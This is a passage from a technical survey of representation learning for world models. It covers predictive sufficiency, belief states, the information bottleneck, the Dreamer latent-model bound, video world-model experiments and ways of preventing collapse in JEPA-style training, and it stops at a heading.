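Many prediction objectives score only the next step, and the table shows how this can discard information needed for later steps. A ball at position 3 moving up and a ball at position 5 moving down will both be at position 4 in the next frame. An encoder that groups pasts by their next-frame forecast merges the two cases. Its 3-bit code is enough to forecast the next frame as well as possible, but not to determine whether the ball will be at 5 or 3 in the frame after that.

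Forecasting a few more steps ahead does not solve the problem in general. For every horizon $k$, Wang and Dai construct a counterexample: a coin toss, then $k$ unrelated tosses, then a repeat of the first result. Just after the first toss, a minimal state for forecasting $k$ steps can drop the result, because the repeat is $k+1$ steps away. One step later, the repeat is within the horizon, but the state no longer holds the information needed to forecast it.

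What does help is a condition on how the state changes. A state is recursive if the system can update it from its previous value and the new observation alone, $z_{t+1}=\tau(z_t,x_{t+1})$. Shalizi and Shalizi report that a recursive state that is sufficient for the next observation is sufficient for the whole future. The original proof covers observations from a discrete set, and Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi extend it to continuous ones. For two steps the reasoning is:

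$$P(x_{t+1},x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t})=P(x_{t+1}\mid z_t)\,P(x_{t+2}\mid z_{t+1})$$

Both factors follow from next-step sufficiency, one at time $t$ and the other at time $t+1$. Since $z_{t+1}$ depends only on $z_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, the right-hand side depends on the past only through $z_t$. The same step works for any number of frames.

The 3-bit code for the ball's next position is not recursive. Suppose its value is 4 and the next frame shows the ball at 4. The new value should be 5 or 3, but the old value and the new frame don't determine which. To be recursive, the code needs a fourth bit for the ball's direction.

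This result is a good reason to prefer a state that the system carries forward to a window of recent frames. Shalizi and Shalizi give an example in which no window is long enough. It is a random sequence of As and Bs in which every run of Bs between two As has an even length. After an odd number of Bs, the next symbol must be a B; otherwise it is a fair coin toss. Two states are enough to track this, and they take about 0.92 bits of memory on average. But a window containing only Bs does not show whether the run so far is odd or even, and a run can be longer than any given window.

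### Belief states and predictive state representations

Researchers who study agents in partly observed worlds arrived at sufficient states by another route. They assume that the world has a hidden state $s_t$ and compute the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. This list of probabilities is the belief state $b_t$. When a new observation arrives, the agent moves the probabilities forward by the laws of the world, multiplies each by how likely that hidden state makes the observation, and rescales them to sum to 1:

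$$b_{t+1}(s')\ \propto\ P(x_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s)\,b_t(s)$$

The belief state is recursive by construction, and it is sufficient because in such a model the past affects the future only through the hidden state. In the ball example, the belief after one frame gives each direction a probability of one half, and the second frame reveals the ball's direction.

A belief state can hold more information than the forecast needs, depending on what the modeller counts as part of the world. If the hidden state includes the five random bits, the belief state records them after every frame and holds 9 bits, although the forecast needs only 4.

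Huang (2026), in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, calculates how much history improves a belief about the hidden state in a simple case. The system has two hidden states and stays in the same one with probability 0.97 at each step, while a sensor gives a noisy reading. At the highest noise level, the best guess from the current reading alone was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the best guess from the whole history.

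Predictive state representations describe the present by the probabilities of a few observable future events instead of by a hidden state. The events are chosen so that their probabilities determine those of all the others. For the ball, forecasts of the next two positions are enough, because they determine its position and direction. Shalizi and Shalizi describe these representations as closely related to causal states but not minimal in general.

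Predictive states are attractive for machine learning because the future itself supplies the training targets. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi show that few targets are needed. If the predictive state has $p$ dimensions, the expected values of $2p+1$ randomly drawn cosine functions of a stretch of future observations determine it with probability 1. This holds under some technical conditions, provided the stretch is long enough for different states to give different futures. So a model does not have to forecast every pixel of the future to have a sufficient state. However, the theorem assumes exact expected values, and a feature that barely shifts them will be difficult to learn from limited data.

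### The information bottleneck

So far nothing puts a price on memory. The information bottleneck, a general method for compressing one quantity while keeping what it says about another, does so explicitly. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, apply it to the past and the future, and look for the encoder that maximises:

$$I(z_t;x_{>t})-\lambda\,I(x_{\le t};z_t)$$

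The weight $\lambda$ is the number of bits of forecast subtracted from a state's score for each bit of memory it uses. For the ball, position and direction score $4-4\lambda$, the last two frames score $4-14\lambda$, and the current frame scores $3-8\lambda$. Position and direction score highest for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Above 1, a bit of memory lowers the score by more than it can raise it, so the best state is empty.

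Still and colleagues prove that, as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the best encoder becomes the one that groups pasts into causal states. The result no longer holds at exactly zero, because every sufficient state gets the same score. For the ball, the 14-bit copy of two frames then scores the same as the 4-bit predictive state.

A predictive objective alone allows the encoder to discard irrelevant detail but does not require it to. If the latent state has spare capacity, it can keep the five random bits without raising the prediction error. Making the encoder discard them takes another constraint, such as a small latent state or a penalty on information.

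When memory does have a price, the best encoder merges pasts according to how similar their forecasts are:

$$P(z\mid x_{\le t})\ \propto\ P(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})\,\Vert\,P(x_{>t}\mid z)\big)\Big)$$

The appearance of the past does not enter this formula. The variational autoencoder's penalty, by contrast, favours dropping whatever contributes little to the pixels.

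Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models*, object to the trade-off and argue that a state should be as small as possible without losing any predictive power. They turn this principle into a loss for a recurrent forecasting model, but the loss adds $\lambda$ times an estimate of the information kept about the past to the squared prediction error, which brings the trade-off back in practice. Their theorem that the best solution is minimal and sufficient also assumes that the prediction error can approach zero, which is impossible if the future contains noise.

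The penalty was still useful in the experiments. The best weight ranged from 0.5 on a set of weather records to 100 on ETTm2, another standard forecasting benchmark. With a weight of 100 on ETTm2, artificial noise in the test data did little more than a third of the harm it did without the penalty. On several datasets, forecasts got worse again once the weight was too large, as expected when compression starts to remove useful information.

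### Which conditions imply which

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) works out how the common training objectives are related for an agent that acts and receives rewards. It treats each objective as an exact condition on the encoder, one that would hold if training succeeded completely. The table applies these conditions to three of the codes for the ball. The last row assumes that the agent earns a point for naming the ball's direction.

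| Condition | Requirement | Current frame | Next position | Position and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation reconstruction | $z_t$ determines $x_t$ | yes | no | no |
| Observation prediction | $z_t$ and the action forecast $x_{t+1}$ as well as the full history does | no | yes | yes |
| Latent prediction | $z_t$ and the action forecast $z_{t+1}$ as well as the full history does | no | no | yes |
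| Recurrence | $z_t$, the action and $x_{t+1}$ determine $z_{t+1}$ | yes | no | yes |
| Reward prediction | $z_t$ and the action give the same expected reward as the full history does | no | no | yes |

Observation prediction and recurrence together imply latent prediction. Recurrence means that the next latent state depends only on the current one, the action and the next observation, and observation prediction means that the current state forecasts that observation as well as the history could. Without recurrence, the implication can fail. The code for the next position, for example, satisfies observation prediction but not latent prediction. Ni and colleagues note that recurrent networks satisfy recurrence by design, whereas transformers, which reprocess the whole history at every step, do not.

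In the other direction, latent prediction and reconstruction together imply observation prediction. If $z_t$ is enough to predict $z_{t+1}$, and a decoder can reconstruct $x_{t+1}$ from $z_{t+1}$, then $z_t$ is enough to predict $x_{t+1}$. Latent prediction alone guarantees very little, because a constant state satisfies it.

A state that satisfies both latent prediction and reward prediction supports the same optimal decisions as the full history, even if it cannot forecast observations. Ni and colleagues add that, conversely, a state satisfies reward prediction if it satisfies latent prediction and gives the correct value of every action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after it. This is because the immediate reward equals the value now minus the expected value one step later (discounted, if later rewards count for less). An agent that learns values through the same encoder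 therefore does not strictly need a separate reward model.

If the world is fully observable, reconstruction implies all the other conditions. The current observation in such a world contains everything about the past that helps predict what comes next. A latent state that determines the observation also contains this information, so it can forecast the next observation, the next latent state and the reward.

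Under partial observability, the argument fails at its first step. A single frame does not show the ball's direction, so a perfect copy of the frame fails all three prediction conditions. Stacking two frames into one observation makes the ball's world fully observable and restores the implication. No stack is large enough to do the same for the sequence with even runs of Bs.

These implications are all-or-nothing, whereas a trained encoder satisfies its condition only approximately. A nearly perfect reconstruction can still lack the ball.

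### Testing whether a state is sufficient

The definition suggests a test: if adding older history to the latent state improves the forecast, the state is not sufficient.

Shalizi and Shalizi use this idea in an algorithm for sequences of symbols. It starts with one state for all histories, then extends the histories by one older symbol at a time and checks statistically whether the forecast of the next symbol changes. If the forecast changes, the algorithm moves the longer history to another state with a matching forecast, or creates a new state if there is none. It then splits states until the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state. With enough data it finds the true causal states, provided there are finitely many and each has a history of limited length that identifies it.

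With continuous data such as video, the same history almost never occurs twice, so we can't estimate its distribution of futures by counting what followed it. *LICORS* (Goerg and Shalizi, 2012) first clusters pasts that look alike, then tests whether different clusters lead to the same distribution of futures. It merges those that do into one state, even if their pasts look different.

For a learned encoder, Huang compares two predictors on held-out data, one that gets only $z_t$ and one that also gets $z_{t-1}$. If adding $z_{t-1}$ clearly improves the predictions, that is evidence that $z_t$ lacks some information useful for forecasting. The two predictors should have similar capacity and training, because otherwise the improvement may come from a stronger predictor rather than from the older state.

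A result of zero proves much less. The extra input is an older latent state, so the test cannot detect anything that the encoder never records, and a constant encoder would pass. Using older observations as the extra input fixes this problem. The result also depends on how far ahead the test predicts. The 3-bit code for the ball's next position passes any test that predicts only one frame ahead.

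Huang tries the test on an artificial bit sequence whose correct answer is known. The probability that the next bit is 1 depends on the last two bits: it is 0.1 after 00, 0.9 after 01, 0.8 after 10 and 0.2 after 11. The encoder sees the last three bits, so the oldest is redundant for predicting the next. The four-state code of the last two bits holds 1.34 nats of information about the history (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the eight-state code of all three holds 1.74, but both hold 0.28 nats about the next bit. The table converts these figures to bits.

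| Code | States | Bits about the history | Bits about the next observation | Fall in squared error from adding the older state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three bits | 8 | 2.50 | 0.405 | about 0 |
| Last two bits | 4 | 1.93 | 0.405 | about 0 |
| Current bit | 2 | 0.98 | 0.028 | 0.114 |

The test correctly flags the code that keeps only the current bit. It passes both larger codes because it cannot detect surplus memory. The codes were made by hand for a tiny process, so the experiment checks the test's logic but gives little evidence of how the test would perform on a large video model.

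To find the minimal code, Huang scored all 4,140 ways of grouping the eight possible histories, using prediction loss plus a penalty on memory. Several codes tied for the best score without the penalty, but the four-state code alone scored best at every positive penalty weight tried up to 0.014.

At a weight of 0.015, the result changed to a two-state code. Its figures match those of a code that records only whether the last two bits are equal, which separates the two low probabilities from the two high ones. This code is not sufficient, but it keeps about 97% of the information about the next bit with half the memory of the four-state code. Storing only the current bit takes almost the same amount of memory but keeps 7% of that information.

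## Reconstruction inside sequence models

A reconstruction loss on single frames does not reward a model for storing the ball's direction. But under the same loss, a model that carries its latent state from one frame to the next can score well on a whole recording only if it also forecasts well.

### Likelihood as a series of forecasts

Suppose we train a model to give real recordings as high a probability as possible. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a recording is a sum of forecasts, one for each frame:

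$$\log p(x_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

This holds for any model that assigns probabilities to sequences, whether or not it has a decoder that reproduces frames. In the example of the ball on a ring of eight positions, the sum rewards remembering the ball's direction. A model that treats every frame separately needs 8 bits per frame. A perfect forecaster needs 8 bits for the first frame, 6 for the second, which reveals the direction, and then only 5 per frame for the random display, which no model can forecast. A model that forgets the direction needs one extra bit for every later frame.

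### Deriving the bound

A sequential latent model has a transition $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})$, which forecasts the next state, and a decoder $p(x_t\mid z_t)$. (If there are actions, the transition depends on them too.) The probability of a recording is an integral over all the state sequences that could have produced it:

$$p(x_{1:T})=\int\prod_{t}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,p(x_t\mid z_t)\;dz_{1:T}$$

For a neural network this integral is intractable. The usual solution is an encoder $q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t)$ that infers the state with the help of the new frame. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over the encoder's states. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives:

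$$\log p(x_{1:T})\ \ge\ \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(x_t\mid z_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, derive this bound for PlaNet, an agent that plans in latent space and was the forerunner of Dreamer. The first term is the familiar reconstruction of the current frame. The second compares the state inferred with the frame to the state forecast without it. Its average splits into two parts:

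$$I(z_t;x_t\mid z_{t-1})+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})$ is the encoder's output averaged over the frames that can follow $z_{t-1}$. The first part is the information that the state takes from the new frame and that was not available from the previous state. The second part is zero if the transition predicts the state as well as possible. The KL term therefore penalizes every bit of the state that could not be predicted from the previous state, as well as poor predictions by the transition. A single-frame variational autoencoder instead penalizes every bit of the state in every frame, including those that the past could have predicted.

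The table shows the charges for the ball from the third frame on, assuming the best possible transition and decoder.

| What the state holds | Bits charged for the state | Bits for the frame, given the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, each frame on its own | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Position | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Position and direction | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Position, direction and random display | 5 | 0 | 5 |

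Storing the direction is now useful, although the decoder still reproduces only the current frame. The reconstruction and prediction objectives agree on everything predictable. They can still differ on the random display, because the likelihood in the last two rows is the same whether the state stores the noise or leaves it to the decoder.

The same applies to the scene with the ball, the screen and the tree. Assume that only a feature's latest value helps forecast its next one. If the state holds the ball to a squared error of 0.25, the forecast for the next frame has a squared error of $0.81\times0.25+0.19$, or about 0.393. Reducing that to 0.25 takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(0.393/0.25)$, or about 0.33 bits.

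| Feature, held to an error of 0.25 | Bits per frame, frames on their own | Bits per frame, given the past |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering screen | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Swaying tree | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Rolling ball | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Modeling sequences instead of single frames raises the benefit of storing the watermark most of all. The watermark never changes, so the model can encode it once and then predict it in every later frame without further information. With a decoder noise variance of 0.25, a single-frame model would ignore it, but a sequence model does better by storing it in any recording longer than 25 frames.

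Huang writes the forecast of the next observation as three steps: infer the current state, move it forward, and decode the result. This architecture does not guarantee a high likelihood, because the networks for these steps can instead learn by matching predicted latent states to encoded ones, as a JEPA does. The decoder is then optional, and the loss need not measure the probability of any observation.

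### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet and the Dreamer agents use a version of this model that splits the latent state in two. A recurrent network computes $h_t$ from the past alone, and $z_t$ adds what comes from the new frame:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_t&=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}) &&\text{memory}\\
\hat z_t&\sim p(z_t\mid h_t) &&\text{forecast without the frame}\\
z_t&\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t) &&\text{inference with the frame}\\
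\hat x_t&\sim p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t) &&\text{decoder}
\end{aligned}$$

The penalty is the divergence between the distributions on the second and third lines. Hafner and colleagues deliberately let a frame affect the state only through the random draw of $z_t$. If the encoder could write into $h_t$ directly, the model could reconstruct the frame without incurring a penalty for the information.

*Dream to Control* (2019), the paper that introduced Dreamer, interprets the KL penalty as an information bottleneck that encourages the model to reconstruct each image from earlier information as far as possible, and to take more from the current image only when necessary. To imagine the future, the model uses predicted latent states in place of states inferred from images. *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (2021) explains that the model feeds these latent states back in, rather than generated images,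 so it can predict many steps ahead without generating any frames.

In PlaNet's experiments on six simulated control tasks, the agent did not learn at all without the random part, and the deterministic part, which makes it easier to remember things over many steps, improved the results. Hafner and colleagues also froze a trained model and fitted small networks to read the simulator's true positions and velocities from the model's state. The state contained most of this information, which remained accurate for longer than the agent's planning horizon when the model ran forward without new frames. The velocities can only have come from combining several frames.

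The bound trains the transition only on one-step predictions. That would be enough for a perfect model, but a model with limited capacity may predict one step ahead well and ten steps ahead poorly. Hafner and colleagues therefore tried adding a latent-space loss on predictions several steps ahead. This loss substantially improved another recurrent model but made the one above slightly worse, so they left it out of the final agent.

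The version in current use changes the price of information. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, applies the KL term twice. Here $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity inside as fixed:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}&=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\Vert\,p]\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}&=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[q\,\Vert\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)
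\end{aligned}$$

The first loss, with weight 1, trains the transition to forecast the encoder's states. The second, with weight 0.1, pushes the encoder towards states that the transition can forecast, but doesn't penalize it for the first nat per frame. Without this allowance, the model might learn states that are trivial to forecast because they contain almost no information.

The reduced weight on the KL penalty is a compromise between kinds of scene. A high weight suits detailed 3D worlds, where an agent can ignore much of what it sees, but some video games need a low weight because a few pixels matter. Hafner and colleagues found that a low weight with one free nat worked across all their tasks without retuning. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) still uses the one-nat floor, and Morihira and colleagues keep both KL terms even though their agent has no decoder. With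 these changes the loss is no longer a bound on the likelihood, so the ties and break-even points above shift in favour of storing more.

### When it pays to store the flickering screen

The screen is the hard case, because the past never helps to forecast it and the model pays the full price in every frame. Its loss therefore has the same form as in a single-frame variational autoencoder. If the state stores the screen with a remaining error $D$, and the decoder's noise variance is $s^2$, the screen adds this much to the loss per frame, in nats:

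$$\frac{D}{2s^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{4}{D}+\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2)$$

The last term, which accounts for the noise itself, matters here because the table compares different noise variances. Leaving the screen out gives $D=4$ and a charge of zero. Otherwise the best choice is $D=s^2$, as before.

| Decoder noise variance | Loss if the state ignores the screen | Loss if the state stores it | Bits stored per frame |
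|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.11 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8.23 | 2.11 | 2 |

A decoder with a noise variance of 4 can model the flicker as noise with no loss of likelihood. If the variance is fixed below 4, storing the screen improves the training objective, and the improvement grows as the variance shrinks. The threshold for posterior collapse is therefore 4 here. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a threshold of 1 in one experiment.

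In practice, the trained state often stores the screen even though a decoder with a learned noise variance could treat it as noise, mainly because most models never learn that variance. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) points out that using plain squared error is equivalent to fixing the variance, and lists PlaNet among the models that do this. PlaNet's variance is 1, so its decoder could not treat our screen as noise. Dreamer makes this worse by reducing the penalty on stored information. With a noise variance of 1 and a tenth of the penalty, the lowest-loss solution leaves an error of 0.1 instead of 1, and the state uses 2.66 bits per frame on the screen instead of 1.

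Learning the variance helps only if the decoder can learn a separate one for the screen. Rybkin and colleagues found that learning a separate variance for each pixel worked worse and was numerically unstable, and they recommend one value for the whole image. Lucas and colleagues show that in a linear model, the best shared value is the average variance of everything the state leaves out. Most of a picture is easy to reconstruct, so this average is far too small for the screen.

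Suppose a frame has 4,096 pixels, each with sensor noise of variance 0.001, and the state already stores everything except the screen. Leaving the screen out raises the decoder's best shared variance from 0.001 to about 0.002, which is too high for every pixel outside the screen. Storing the screen lowers the loss by about 1,390 nats per frame, even after including the roughly 4 nats that storing it adds.

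If the screen covers 100 pixels that brighten and dim together, storing it still lowers the loss by about 180 nats even when the decoder has a separate variance for each pixel, because the decoder treats the pixels' noise as independent. The tie in the table requires a decoder whose noise is correlated across pixels in the same way as the flicker, and ordinary image decoders lack this.

### Decoders that also see the past

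A decoder can take the previous frame as a second input. The chain rule allows this because the forecast of $x_t$ may depend on anything that came before it. The reconstruction term becomes $\log p(x_t\mid z_t,x_{t-1})$, and the latent state only has to supply information missing from the previous frame. For the ball on the ring, the previous frame narrows the position to two possibilities, so the latent state needs only 1 bit about the position instead of 3. The decoder can copy the watermark from the previous frame.

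Dreamer's decoder already works this way, since it receives $h_t$ as well as $z_t$. As a result, $z_t$ alone no longer describes the scene, and a probe on it might find no watermark. Rybkin and colleagues note a similar effect in models whose decoders generate an image piece by piece, where the decoder may represent important factors that the latent state then omits. Dreamer's agent loses nothing because it also receives $h_t$, but a planner that receives only $z_t$ could miss whatever stays still.

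The past frame does not remove the screen's flicker from the latent state, because the flicker is new in every frame. The loss has to penalize unpredictable content to make the encoder less likely to store it.

### Making the latents of a video model predictable

Most video world models have no such penalty, because engineers freeze the encoder before they train the world model. In an October 2026 study, Scardecchia and Yang tested whether also training the encoder for predictability improves the generated video.

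The first experiment used an artificial world of two predictable numbers and a hundred noisy ones. With a latent state of 100 entries, reconstruction alone produced latents that were as hard to forecast as the raw observations. A contrastive objective alone produced latents that were easy to forecast but reconstructed the observation very poorly. Weighting the two objectives equally kept almost the full reconstruction quality and made the error in forecasting the next latent almost 50 times lower than with reconstruction alone.

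A state that reproduces the noise must contain it, but it can still count as predictable in this study, probably because Scardecchia and Yang measure forecasting error as a share of the latent's variance. An encoder can represent the signal at a large scale and the noise at a small one, which keeps that share low while the decoder can still recover both. The KL penalty depends on the number of bits regardless of scale, so it would not fall in the same way.

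The main experiments used 53,192 videos of a robot arm. Scardecchia and Yang fine-tuned an existing image autoencoder, froze it, and trained a diffusion model on its latents. The diffusion model generates future latents by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In the first comparison, they trained each autoencoder to the same reconstruction error, so that the latents differed more in form than in how much of the image they preserved.

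Adding latent prediction to the reconstruction loss lowered the pixel error of the generated video by 3% on held-out videos and 14% on other robot setups. When the diffusion model used two denoising steps instead of ten, the reduction was 22.5%. Contrastive prediction also helped, but forecasting the next frame in pixels barely did. A plausible reason is that a pixel forecast rewards the encoder for including useful information but doesn't penalize it for including unpredictable detail. With latent prediction, however, the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction error.

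The past-conditioned decoder eases this conflict. With the ordinary decoder, raising the weight of latent prediction from 0 to 0.7 increased the reconstruction error by 54%. Giving the decoder the previous frame lowered that error by 17 to 25% at every weight. With this decoder and a weight of 0.5, the autoencoder reconstructed as well as the ordinary one trained on reconstruction alone, and a linear model left about half as much of the latent's variance unexplained. But the decoder came to depend on the previous frame. Disabling that input multiplied the error by about 1.8 at a weight of 0 and by about five at 0.7.

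In the last comparison, every fine-tuned autoencoder received the same 80,000 updates, with a weight of 0.7 for the temporal objectives. Besides latent prediction, the comparison also included inverse dynamics, which infers the robot's action from two successive latents. FVD, the Fréchet video distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos. Lower is better in every column.

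| Autoencoder | Error in forecasting the next latent | Pixel error, held-out videos | Pixel error, other robot setups | Pixel error, end of long videos | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, ordinary decoder | 0.253 | 14.8 | 34.8 | 46.8 | 42.7 |
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 0.232 | 14.3 | 36.2 | 47.9 | 39.1 |
| Reconstruction, past-conditioned decoder | 0.212 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 36.0 |
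| Inverse dynamics, past-conditioned decoder | 0.155 | 13.1 | 27.9 | 39.4 | 33.2 |
| Latent prediction, past-conditioned decoder | 0.046 | 14.3 | 27.5 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

Latent prediction reduced the error in forecasting the next latent by 80% compared with ordinary reconstruction, while inverse dynamics reduced it by 33% and the decoder change alone by 9%. The video improved much less. Latent prediction lowered the pixel error by 24% on other robot setups and by 18% at the end of long videos, but barely changed it on ordinary held-out videos. More than half of the gain on other setups came from the decoder change.

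The most predictable latents also gave the worst FVD. Inverse dynamics had more than three times the latent error but did better on held-out videos and on FVD. Lower weights on latent prediction, between 0.1 and 0.5, improved FVD over reconstruction with the same decoder. So predictability helps up to a point, but the lowest latent error doesn't reliably identify the best video model.

The practical gains were larger. The world model reached the baseline's final perceptual error 7.6 and 8.8 times sooner with the two temporal objectives, and 1.8 times sooner with the decoder change alone. Scardecchia and Yang also ran three robot control programs inside each world model and compared their success rates with those of real robots. With ten denoising steps, the correlation was 0.51 for the baseline and 0.62 for latent prediction, a difference that could be chance. With two steps, it was 0.21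 for the baseline and 0.67 for latent prediction, which is much harder to attribute to chance, although each model was trained only once.

Some of these gains depend on the encoder and on the size of the world model. With DINOv2, an encoder trained to recognise image content, a weight of 0.1 improved every measure, but larger weights made most of them worse. In a test with a larger world model, latent prediction still helped on other robot setups and with two denoising steps, but it no longer helped on ordinary held-out videos and helped less on long ones. A larger model may be better at forecasting difficult latents.

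## Predicting in latent space and the problem of collapse

Scardecchia and Yang's video experiments always combined latent prediction with a reconstruction loss, so an encoder that discarded the frame's content would have had a high loss. A JEPA for video has no decoder and trains on the latent-space error alone. Its target is the encoder's own output for the next frame, so the encoder can lower the error by changing the target as well as by giving the predictor better information. If the target were the frame itself, the encoder could lower the error only by giving the predictor better information.

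### A target that the encoder can change

Suppose the latent state has two entries, one for the rolling ball and one for the flickering screen, both at their original scale. The best forecast of the ball is 0.9 times its current value, which leaves a squared error of 0.19. The best forecast of the screen is its average, which leaves an error of 4. Dropping the screen cuts the total from 4.19 to 0.19, and dropping the ball as well cuts it to zero. Training can approach zero gradually, because halving every entry of the latent state cuts the error to a quarter, and the falling loss can be mistaken for progress.

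Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same latent state, from dimensional collapse, where the latent states vary in only a few directions. By that definition, losing the screen is a small, desirable dimensional collapse.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed JEPA as part of a design for machines that learn to predict and plan. JEPA encodes the target as well as the input. Lecture slides from Temple University summarise the main argument for doing this despite the risk of collapse, which is that the encoder can leave out irrelevant details of the target, so the predictor does not have to forecast them. The design also allows the predictor an extra input for the part of the future that the past does not determine, and different values of this input give different forecasts. Meta AI similarly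 criticises generative models for trying to fill in every missing bit of information although the world is inherently unpredictable.

This argument is stronger against reconstruction than against predicting pixels. A next-frame loss does not reward storing the flicker either, because the current flicker does not help predict the next one. The flicker adds an error of 4 to this loss that no encoder can reduce.

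The approach has worked well for classifying still images. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, a linear probe on I-JEPA classified 79.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77.2% for a masked autoencoder that had an encoder of the same size and trained for over five times as many passes through the data. The two methods also hide different parts of the image, so predicting in latent space may not explain the whole difference.

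### Negative examples, variance and covariance

Contrastive prediction avoids collapse by using negative examples, which are the latent states of unrelated observations. The state only has to keep enough information to distinguish the true future from these examples. If the negative examples come from other recordings, the watermark alone is enough.

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) needs no negative examples. It adds two penalties, computed over a batch of latent states. Leaving out weights and averaging, they are:

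$$\sum_j\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)}\big)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2$$

The first term penalises any entry with a standard deviation below 1, which rules out a constant encoder and stops the gradual shrinking. The second penalises correlated entries, so the encoder can't satisfy it by copying the ball into every entry. Neither term requires the encoder to record the ball, and an encoder that records only each video's static background can satisfy both.

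Uncorrelated entries can still be redundant. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. $X$ and $|X|$ have zero covariance, and the pair $(X,|X|)$ varies in two directions, but $|X|$ adds no information because $X$ determines it.

Demirel and colleagues use the example to explain a practical problem. Many image systems apply the loss to the output of an extra network, the projector, and discard that network after training. A projector can turn the pair $(X,0)$ into $(X,|X|)$, so its output varies in two directions even though the retained state varies in only one. They found this pattern in VICReg, LeJEPA and a related method called VISReg. Adding a penalty directly on the retained state improved on LeJEPA and VISReg, both on ImageNet and on average across eight other image datasets.

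### A slowly updated target

I-JEPA computes its targets with a second encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ follow the trained encoder's weights $\theta$ at a distance:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta$$

When $\tau$ is close to 1, the copy changes slowly. Training also stops the gradient at the target, treating the target as fixed when computing the encoder's update. The encoder can therefore no longer lower the loss directly by moving the target towards the forecast.

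This remedy does not explicitly require the state to keep anything. A constant encoder with a constant copy still has zero loss, and once both are constant, training does not change them. What the state keeps depends on which features grow during training before both become constant.

### The Gaussian constraint

Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Their method, LeJEPA, published in November 2025, trains the latent states to follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. It uses no slow copy or stopped gradients.

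The argument for this target assumes that we don't know the later task. Suppose we fit a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If the latent state has more spread in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which the probe is more biased than it would be with equal spread. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) object that this concerns only the worst case, and that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal spread.

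The penalty itself is called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). It projects a batch of $N$ latent states onto random directions $a$ and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard bell curve:

$$N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{j}e^{\,is\,a^{\top}z_j}-e^{-s^2/2}\Big|^2w(s)\,ds$$

Here $i$ is the imaginary unit and $w(s)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. For a constant encoder, the average inside the bars has absolute value 1 at every $s$, while the bell curve's term falls towards zero as $|s|$ grows, so the penalty is large. If the projections match the bell curve in every direction, the whole distribution is Gaussian. VICReg constrains only variances and covariances, and *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes it as a degenerate special case of SIGReg. For example, $X$ and $|X|$ have zero covariance, so VICReg's covariance term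 does not penalise the pair $(X,|X|)$, even though it takes only three values and is therefore far from Gaussian.

SIGReg's test is much weaker with batches of practical size than the theory suggests. Das and Chaudhari took batches of 256 latent states with 64 entries each, forced them into a 32-dimensional subspace, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic Gaussian. More random directions did not help, but larger batches did. Das and Chaudhari propose a replacement that controls the lengths of the latent states and the angles between them separately. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

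A penalty can also be too weak relative to the prediction loss to prevent collapse. In one group of runs in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), the representations used only a few directions despite SIGReg, apparently because the squared-error term, which pushes towards collapse, outweighed it.

### Variety without content

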